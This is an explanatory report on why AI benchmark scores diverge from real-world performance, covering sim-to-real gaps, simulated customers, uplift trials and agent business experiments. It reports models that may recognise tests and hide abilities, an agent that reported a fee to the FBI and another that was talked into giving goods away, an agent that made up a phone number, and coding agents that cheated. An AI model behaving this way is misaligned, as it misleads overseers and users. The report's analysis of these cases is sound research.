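Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Unlike the other elicitation methods, it changes the model's weights, so the result is arguably a different model. Safety testers still care about it because anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune them.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models straight after their initial training with the best results of later training. For each amount of computation used in initial training, it estimated a score that only about 2% of further-trained models exceed, using scores from several thousand models. Models with only initial training were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, but were well below it on hard competition mathematics and on following instructions.

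A low score from an original model is therefore weaker evidence of inability in mathematics than in factual knowledge. The mathematics level also kept rising over time, so a model tested once could look worse and worse relative to what people can get from the same computation. But Zhang and colleagues grouped models by computation rather than following each one through fine-tuning, so part of the difference may come from better initial training data, which better elicitation could not add to an old model.

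### Which set-up counts

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which set-up should represent a model. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way, and because ARC Prize expects a truly general AI to manage without special help. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, since those are closest to what customers get.

OpenAI is right that testing models under identical conditions can make a comparison unfair. A harness that discards reasoning hurts performance more in models trained to rely on that reasoning. AISI's results support OpenAI's point, because the same token limit held back newer models more than older ones.

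If each company chooses its own set-up, it can keep adjusting it until the score looks good. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, call this "benchmaxxing". A company's preferred harness may also differ from what a customer builds, though this is less of a concern for Astra because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on.

A buyer choosing between models needs results under matched budgets, preferably in the harness the buyer will use. Astra's lead over Sol is large enough that a change of harness would not erase it, but a lead of a few points might disappear. A test meant to rule out a dangerous ability should not use the standard harness if attackers have access to a stronger one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a safety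 threshold. The test should allow at least as large a budget as a plausible attacker could have. It should also credit repeated attempts if the attacker could recognise success and keep trying after failures, which is less likely on a network whose defenders would notice the failed attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a curve of performance against computation, and stating the prompts, tools, feedback and number of attempts used. Many published papers leave these settings out. With a curve, a hobbyist with $10 and a state agency with $10,000 could each find the score for their budget. If the curve was still rising at the largest amount of computation tested, both could see that the test had stopped too early. ARC Prize has taken a step in this direction by promising to report both harnesses, and AISI now tests at several budgets. None of these measures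 would reveal an ability that a model held back because it recognised the test.

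## What is the simulation-reality gap, and does it apply to language models?

A test can also mislead because its setting differs from the real one. The simulation-reality gap is the difference between a system's performance in a simulated setting and its performance in the real setting that the simulation stands for. In robotics, engineers train and test controllers in simulation because physical trials are slow and a bad controller can damage the robot, but a controller that does well in simulation often fails on the real machine.

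Researchers were writing about a "reality gap" by the 1990s. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved neural networks in simulation to steer a small wheeled robot. The networks worked on the real robot when the simulated sensors and motors were about as noisy as the real ones. When the noise levels were very different, the networks relied on quirks of the simulation and failed on the robot.

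Domain randomisation, which spread through robotics in the late 2010s, makes it less important for a simulation to match reality exactly. During training, developers randomly vary the simulation's textures, masses, friction and sensor noise over a wide range, so that real conditions are likely to fall within it. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) mentions four-legged robots that learned to walk this way in simulation and then coped well in reality.

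### Four sources of difference

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that language models that use tools have the same problem. They define the gap as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it has observed so far. ψ_s is a measure of performance in simulation, such as the success rate, and ψ_r is the same measure in reality. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks in simulation and 55% in reality has a G of 25 percentage points. Like the capability gap, G is positive when the test overstates the agent's performance.

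An agent observes something, acts, changes its surroundings and receives a reward, and a simulation can get any of these steps wrong. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much errors in each step affect tool use. They took 199 clean requests from five existing benchmarks and made 3,522 disturbed versions, with each kind of disturbance based on a bug report from real agent software or a published study. They tested 21 models, all but one of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The last column of the table below shows the average drop in accuracy across those models.

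| Source | Example for a robot | Example for a language agent | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Glare hides an obstacle from the camera | The user's request contains typos | 3 |
| Action | A motor turns further than the command specified | Two tools have the same name | 15 |
| Transition | The floor is more slippery than the simulated one | A tool times out | 29 |
| Reward | The score ignores damage to furniture | The score ignores how slow or expensive a tool is | 41 |

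The researchers disturbed every request, so these drops are not estimates of G in real use. In the transition tests, the first tool call always failed. If 2% of first calls fail in a real product, a 29-point drop on those requests adds only about 0.6 points to the gap. The scoring also gave no credit to a model that told the user to try again later, although that is a sensible reply to some errors, such as a rejected login. For one of the smaller models, replies without a new tool call made up 47% of the failures.

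The reward figure needs even more careful interpretation. In these tests, a wrong tool might have a name ending in "_Fast" or "_Budget", and models often chose it even when its description listed a higher cost. The misleading name changes what the model reads but not how the grader scores the answer, so this could equally count as an observation problem. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorted disturbances differently and found that corrupted tool output did the most harm. The four sources are a useful checklist for test designers, but nobody has settled which is the largest.

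Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also tried domain randomisation, training a model with 3 billion parameters on disturbed requests. Reward disturbances lowered its accuracy by 33.1 points, compared with 45.0 for a version trained on clean requests. Failed tool calls lowered it by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5, although the training data contained no failed calls. Accuracy on clean requests stayed about the same. The improvement on failed calls is the better evidence for the method, since it can't come from practice on the same errors. Practice explains much of the improvement on reward disturbances. When the training data left out reward disturbances, accuracy on them rose only from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when the data included them.

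### Chinese requests and English tools

Requests in other languages are a clearer case of an observation gap, because only the text that the agent reads changes. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, used an English benchmark in which a model has to choose a function and fill in its parameters. They translated the users' requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the functions and the expected answers in English. Liu and colleagues list the resulting error rates:

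| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-5's error rate roughly doubled from English to Chinese, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rose more than eightfold. A company choosing between them based on the English results would have picked Qwen3-Next-80B, but GPT-5 made far fewer errors in Chinese.

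The models usually understood the Chinese requests. When a user asks in Chinese about the weather in New York, a model may choose the right function but enter the city's name in Chinese, which a tool that accepts only English can't use. When Luo and colleagues left the words needed for the parameters in English and translated the rest, several models, including GPT-5, made fewer errors, and some did as well as they had in English. With Igbo, the models copied the user's words less often, but misunderstandings caused a larger share of the errors. Telling a model to use English values, or translating the request first, reduced errors in Chinese and Hindi, but not to the English level.

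Some of the errors come from the test. Luo and colleagues accepted translations that kept only the general meaning, such as "a large bed" for "queen-size bed", but the answer key still required the original phrase. The 28.5% therefore probably overstates GPT-5's difficulty with Chinese, by an unknown amount. Faults of this kind can have a large effect on scores. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.2 points lower on maths problems in French than in English. Correcting the data and the program that read the answers reduced the difference to 0.8 points.

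The correct answer also depends on the tool. The scoring rule in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) requires values in the user's language, so it would accept the Chinese city name and reject the English one. A tester has to know which kind of tool the agent will use before deciding which calls are errors.

Hua Wei and Xiyang Hu worked on the proposal by Liu and colleagues, the translation study and *AgentRobustBench*. Much of this evidence that the robotics framework suits language agents therefore comes from one research group.

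### Wrong level, right ranking

Like a benchmark with inflated scores, a simulation can give the wrong success rates and still rank systems correctly. Kadian and colleagues call this quality "predictivity". They measure it by testing several systems in simulation and in reality and calculating the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means no linear relationship.

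Researchers scanned a lab room to build a simulated copy and sent nine navigation models along the same routes in both, with 405 runs in each. The real runs took 40.5 hours. Under roughly the settings of a 2019 competition, nearly all the models reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success rates in reality varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, partly because the simulated test was saturated.

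The models had also learned to cut corners by sliding along walls, which the simulated robot did whenever it hit one. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. After the researchers turned sliding off and left out simulated motor noise, the correlation for success rose to 0.84. On a second score, which measured how short each successful route was, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88, and the number of pairs of models in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

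The nine models' route scores averaged 0.57 in reality, 0.67 in the original simulation and 0.52 in the corrected one, so the average G went from about +0.10 to −0.05. The corrected simulation slightly understated the models' scores, but it was a better guide than the original to which model to choose.

However, the correlation of 0.84 is imprecise because it comes from only nine models. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 0.97. The researchers also picked the settings that gave the highest correlation for these nine models in this room, so the correlation would probably be weaker for other models.

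Newer simulators have done well on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for the success rate on general manipulation tasks, but 0.74 across all tasks.

Correlation tests ranking only indirectly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that it can be unstable when systems perform about equally well in reality. An alternative, which *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses, is the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, the tester finds the other systems that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real score among those pairs. The average of these differences is 0 if the ranking is perfect, and it stays small if the simulation only swaps systems whose real scores are nearly equal.

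In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a real home in simulation and ran three systems on matched household tasks in both the real and simulated homes. Two of the systems, InternVLA-A1.5 and OpenWAM-Alpha, are models trained to control robots directly. The third, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, uses a language model that controls the robot by writing code.

| System | Average, simulation | Average, reality | Manipulation, simulation | Manipulation, reality |
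|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | 34.2 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 33.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

All three systems had a lower average in reality, but their order stayed the same. On manipulation, the two weaker systems swapped places, with OpenWAM-Alpha leading by 2.7 points in simulation and InternVLA-A1.5 leading by 0.7 in reality. The mean maximum rank violation is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0)/3, or about 0.5 points, so choosing the wrong one of the two would have made little difference to real performance. The same two systems also swapped places in open-ended scenarios, such as preparing dinner. But these trials are an easy test of the simulator, because they compare only three systems and one is far ahead.

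### Simulated customers

A language agent's surroundings often include a person, and many tests use another language model to play that person. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, a model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 language models in the customer's role with 451 people recruited to play the same customers on the same 165 tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 each time.

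The simulation-reality gap includes a behavioural gap, in how customers act, and an evaluative gap, in how the conversation is judged. When GPT-4o simulated customers, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, whereas people left things out. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while the models often politely changed their approach.

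These habits make the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%, which is a G of about 14 points. With four models trained specifically to imitate people, it succeeded less often than with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty following the instructions for playing the customer, so the negative G doesn't mean that the simulated customers were realistically demanding.

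Zhou, Sun and colleagues compare the simulators using an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four cover behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and one compares the customers' ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

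The evaluative gap appeared in both model ratings and automatic scores. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale, though it rated task completion slightly lower. τ-bench's own grader checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Passing this check was no evidence that the customer would consider the conversation a success, since people judged 67% of the conversations that passed and 70.6% of those that failed to be successful.

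The customer's verdict isn't always the right standard, though. A customer will probably be pleased to get a refund that the airline's policy forbids, but the grader is right to fail the agent for giving it. Some of the disagreement may also come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks and grading. The participants were also playing the role of customers, and most were English speakers in the United States. Real customers with their own money at stake might be less patient, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than the one measured here.

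### A model may recognise the test

The robots' navigation models slid along walls because training had rewarded it, which didn't require them to detect that they were in a simulation. A language model's training data includes descriptions of AI tests, so the model may recognise a test from clues such as a made-up company or an unusually tidy task. It might then behave differently than in real use.

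In 2025, researchers showed language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The strongest models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. During 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers also reported that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. This evidence doesn't establish how often models recognise tests. A model that answers correctly when asked might not have considered the question otherwise, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

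Recognising a test affects the result only if it changes what the model does. In some experiments, researchers made models less likely to treat a scenario as a test, for example by altering the models' internal activity, and the models then misbehaved more often. This matters most for tests of honesty and safety. There is much less evidence that recognising a benchmark changes how well models do ordinary maths or programming.

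In the formula for G, the policy π stays the same even if the model acts differently in a test, because clues that it is being tested are part of the observation, and the policy includes how the model responds to them. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, G is positive for a measure of good behaviour. If it hides an ability in the test, G is negative for a measure of that ability.

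Past accuracy is also a less reliable guide to a simulation's future accuracy if models can recognise the simulation. It might have ranked older models correctly because none of them recognised it, and then misrank a newer model that does. Developers can try to remove the clues, but they can't confirm success just by checking that the model has stopped mentioning tests, because training may have stopped it from mentioning them without stopping it from recognising them.

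### Where the comparison with robots fails

The gap G is only defined if a test represents a particular real setting. Competition maths problems and the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 don't simulate any workplace, so there is no real-world performance ψ_r to subtract. Their problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. Making them more realistic can't solve this until someone decides which real setting they should resemble.

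For software, by contrast, parts of the simulation can be almost exact. An agent working on SWE-bench edits real code from real projects, with no need to approximate friction or camera noise. When METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, the maintainers' review and the tests were applied to the same work. The difference in results was a reward gap, and more realistic files or tools would not have removed it.

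Reality can be easier than simulation for language models, although robotics researchers usually expect it to be harder. A sandbox may have no internet access, a tight token limit and nobody to answer questions, while in an office a colleague could supply a missing file or correct a misunderstanding. Robots sometimes do better in reality too. In one task from *X2Real*, a model put a spoon into a bowl every time in the real world but only 80% of the time in simulation.

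A developer who assumes reality is harder may add typos, failed tool calls and difficult customers to a test that already understates the model's capability, which would widen the negative gap. To learn the sign of G, the developer needs a measurement from the real setting, such as a field trial or the accounts of a business that an agent runs.

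## What happens when test scores are checked against real use?

Researchers have made measurements of this kind in medicine, biology, software and retail. Most of the studies gave some people a model and compared their results with those of people who had none. Such a study measures the model's benefit, which is different from its capability:

benefit = outcome with the model − outcome without it

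Even a very capable model can bring no benefit. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 90% of cases correctly, and the doctor follows the model's advice only when it matches the doctor's own opinion. The doctor's accuracy stays at 90%, although the model is as good at diagnosis as the doctor. A disappointing result can come from the user, the way the work is organised or the choice of task. Researchers need other evidence, such as the model's score when it works alone, to tell whether the model caused a disappointing result.

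In these trials, actual capability means how well a model typically performs in use, often with users who have had little practice. In the iPhone app experiment at the end of the section, it means the best a model can do with money and help.

### Patients, students and doctors

In 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. For the choice of care, the figures were 56.3% and less than 44.2%. The people using models did no better than the control group on either question.

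The capability gap for an ordinary user was therefore about 60 points on conditions and 12 on care. People often left important details out of their messages, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but the user didn't include it in the final answer. These failures also partly reflect a weakness in the models. A doctor asks patients about missing symptoms, and a model that fails to ask lacks part of the skill.

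All three models date from 2024, and newer trials with other kinds of users have found clear gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases with or without a language model. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings matter, which may be why they gained so much more than the public did. But the two trials also used different models and cases, so we can't determine the reason by comparing them.

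*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since extended with 2026 models, used 100 cases built from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each of 101 practising US physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. Specialists and other physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a certain blood test, and a grading program based on language models checked which of them each plan included.

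Physicians did better with AI than without it, but they still scored below the best models working alone. In the cases where they consulted the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and they often left out good advice it gave. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did as they had used it.

The scoring may explain some of the physicians' shortfall. The grader often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it, and experienced doctors may not write down what seems obvious. Eight language models had also suggested the possible actions, which could favour plans that read like a model's. Still, the instructions asked the physicians for complete plans, and the grader agreed with human physicians about as well as those physicians agreed with each other.

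Language models have saturated the older tests of medical knowledge, but their own plans for these cases weren't as good as those results suggest. Depending on the system, the plans carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because they omitted something important. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. A model's exam score can therefore overstate how well it advises on a case, and its score on the case can overstate how well a doctor does with its help. The study didn't follow patients, so the effect on their health is unknown.

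A product's design can recover some of the benefit that inexperienced users miss. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, from October 2026, describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. The researchers compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about equally safe. People who used the agents also more often said they felt prepared. Feeling prepared doesn't guarantee better care, but the trial tested a remedy for the problem in the Oxford study, where users had to work out for themselves what to tell the model.

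### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Two studies of biology novices used models from about the same period, but one used written tests and the other took place in a laboratory. Results on the written tests suggested that models would help a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems from eight test sets to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the web.

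Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, as in the medical studies, so the novices had failed to get the most out of the models even before any lab work.

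*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, worked without human guidance over 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other could use only the web. The developers' safety classifiers, which might have blocked some answers, were off.

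The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the web group (6.6%). Because success was so rare, a trial of this size would probably not have found a statistically significant difference even if models had doubled the 6.6% rate.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step.

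Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with some harm, no effect or a large benefit.

It is fairly clear that a large advantage on paper shrank to a small and uncertain one in the laboratory. But the two headline figures, 4.16 and 1.42, don't show that the written tests overstated the benefit threefold. The first is for answers to questions and the second is for physical work, and ratios also depend on how well people do without help. Since 55.3% of the web group managed to grow the cells, no tool could have raised that success rate by more than a factor of about 1.8.

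Part of the loss came from the models' errors. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A specialist might have spotted the mistakes or got better answers with better prompts, so the result doesn't show the most the models can do. Some of the work also needed manual skill, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

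A safety team should be careful about taking reassurance from this trial. It estimated how much mid-2025 models helped a typical novice over eight weeks, but the team may be more worried about a determined person with a 2026 model and no deadline.

### Experienced programmers

METR's first trial of AI coding tools is often cited as proof that good benchmark scores don't carry over to real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

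The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had found that AI saved time. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass, and AI cut the time they took by 56%.

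The slowdown reflects how useful AI was in one particular setting. These developers knew their code thoroughly, so a model could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that their results don't imply that AI is useless in other realistic settings.

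METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. A negative change in the table means that AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where AI helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection bias worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

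Most of these problems would make AI look less helpful than it is, so METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than those in the table. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. How much time they save is still uncertain, because people become harder to recruit for experiments that require working without the tools as the tools become more useful.

Surveys avoid that difficulty but depend on people's own estimates. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed increases more than value when people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project barely needed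 a dashboard, the gain in value is small.

The respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial and the survey asked different people different questions, but the developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to doubt the larger claims. METR closely examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public output from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

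### More code but fewer extra releases

Records of what programmers publish don't depend on their memories. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools, and compared users of the tools with similar developers. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by a cumulative 140% once interactive agents were included, and by 180% once agents that work on their own were added.

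Much less of this reached the public. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that human work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build, limits the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. A standard economic formula shows how strong the limit can be. With that elasticity and equal weight on both inputs,

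output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of AI-assisted coding and *H* the amount of human work, both set to 1 at the start. If *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% that the researchers observed.

Developers chose whether to use AI, so those who adopted it may have been the ones who expected to write more code. Commits are also an imperfect measure, because an agent may commit more often than a person would. Both problems could inflate the 180% figure. Even a capable model could produce this pattern if reviewers were short of time or nobody wanted another app. The model would be part of the cause if reviewers were short of time because its code needed so much correction, and METR's study, in which maintainers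 reviewed AI patches, suggests that some of it did.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Having an agent run a business by itself shows its capability more directly, since no user affects the result. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business roles, released a simulated version called Vending-Bench in early 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, while a formula determines how much customers buy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely. In its worst run, it decided to close the business and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

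In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. Anthropic's employees could talk Claudius into a discount, but the customers in Vending-Bench couldn't, because they were simulated with a formula.

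The simulation therefore seems to have overstated how well such an agent would run a real shop. Nobody can calculate *G*, the difference between simulated and real performance, from these results, because the model, the goods and the length of the trial all differed between the two.

The second phase used newer models in several locations, and Anthropic reported a profit each week. But when staff at the *Wall Street Journal* tried to manipulate the agent, they persuaded it to give everything away for free. The profits depended on customers who weren't trying very hard to cheat the shop. Journalists looking for weaknesses aren't typical customers, but any shop open to the public would attract a few people like them.

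In the third phase, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna's job is to make a profit. It chooses the products, designs the brand and hires human employees. This should be a much better test than a few weeks in an office, because the customers are strangers and the shop has to pay rent.

### An app for $1,000

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also underestimate what agents can do. A benchmark needs many tasks, so its designers can't spend thousands of dollars on each one. Nobody is there to help when an agent meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to block automated visitors, so the agent fails the task even if it could have done the rest.

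Some researchers propose adding "open-world evaluations," in which evaluators give an agent one long task in a real or realistic setting, step in when it gets stuck on something incidental, and study the record of its actions in detail. Their project for running such tests regularly is called CRUX.

In the first CRUX experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers cared less about the code than about the steps that coding benchmarks leave out, such as publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent built and submitted a breathing exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

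The agent made two main errors. It couldn't find login details the team had already given it, so a person had to step in. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. The team intervened five times, but four of those interventions were due to Apple's rules or faults in the test set-up.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. The researchers had also put about eight hours of work and $50 into preparing the software, though a spammer would need to do that only once. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing because the same method could produce thousands of apps.

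This result fits with the finding that AI has increased coding much more than releases. Here an agent handled most of the release process, so that process may not limit output for long. But an accepted app isn't necessarily useful, and CRUX didn't test whether there was demand for another breathing app.

Another experiment in the survey by Kapoor and colleagues is better evidence that help matters. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and presented solutions that cheated. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the network solved kinds of problems that it had not seen in training. A benchmark that didn't allow human help would have recorded only the failures. But the people who guided Claude Code deserve some of the credit for its success, and it is hard to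 say how much.

Each of these experiments has a sample of one. One success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 100% for the success rate. Another run might fail, other researchers can't repeat the test exactly because websites and Apple's reviewers change, and differences between two models could be due to chance. The CRUX team had also done two dry runs to find faults in its set-up, so its one attempt came after some practice.

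Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this, and say that open-world evaluations shouldn't be used to compare the accuracy of different models. They reply that the experiments can instead give an early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread, and reveal problems that don't show up in an average score. To make the results easier to check, they recommend that evaluators state in advance what help they will allow, report the cost and publish the agent's logs.

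The reply works for claims about what is possible. One published app disproves the claim that no agent can get through Apple's process with so little help, and Apple didn't need a precise success rate to start preparing for spam. But a company that wants an agent to handle its app releases does need that rate, and would have to run the task many more times to get it. CRUX also had no benchmark score for the same task to compare with its result, so it shows that an agent had this ability but not how far any benchmark had understated it.

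## How can the gap grow without anyone noticing?

The researchers who got an app into Apple's App Store had a real result but no benchmark score to compare it with. The opposite is much more common. Developers publish scores with nearly every new model, but people seldom measure what the model does outside the tests, and they rarely measure it again when the model or the work changes. The gap can therefore grow while every published number looks normal:

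change in gap = change in nominal capability − change in actual capability

A chart of benchmark scores shows only the change in nominal capability, so the gap can grow without the chart looking unusual. Models may improve in ways the test can't measure while scores stay flat, which makes the gap more negative. Scores may also rise faster than the quality of real work, which makes the gap more positive.

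Measuring actual capability is slow and expensive. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a review that found 4,609 evaluations of language models in medicine, only 19 of them prospective randomised trials. Kapoor and colleagues mention that an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude build a single program, a C compiler. A hundred tasks of that size would cost about $2 million for each new model. Cheaper measures also tend to replace expensive ones. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long tasks, for experts to grade, but the commonly reported results come from a version that a language model grades.

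### Ceilings and test conditions

Once a benchmark is saturated, further improvements in a model barely raise its score, so nearly all of each improvement adds to the gap. The flat score can look like evidence that progress has stopped.

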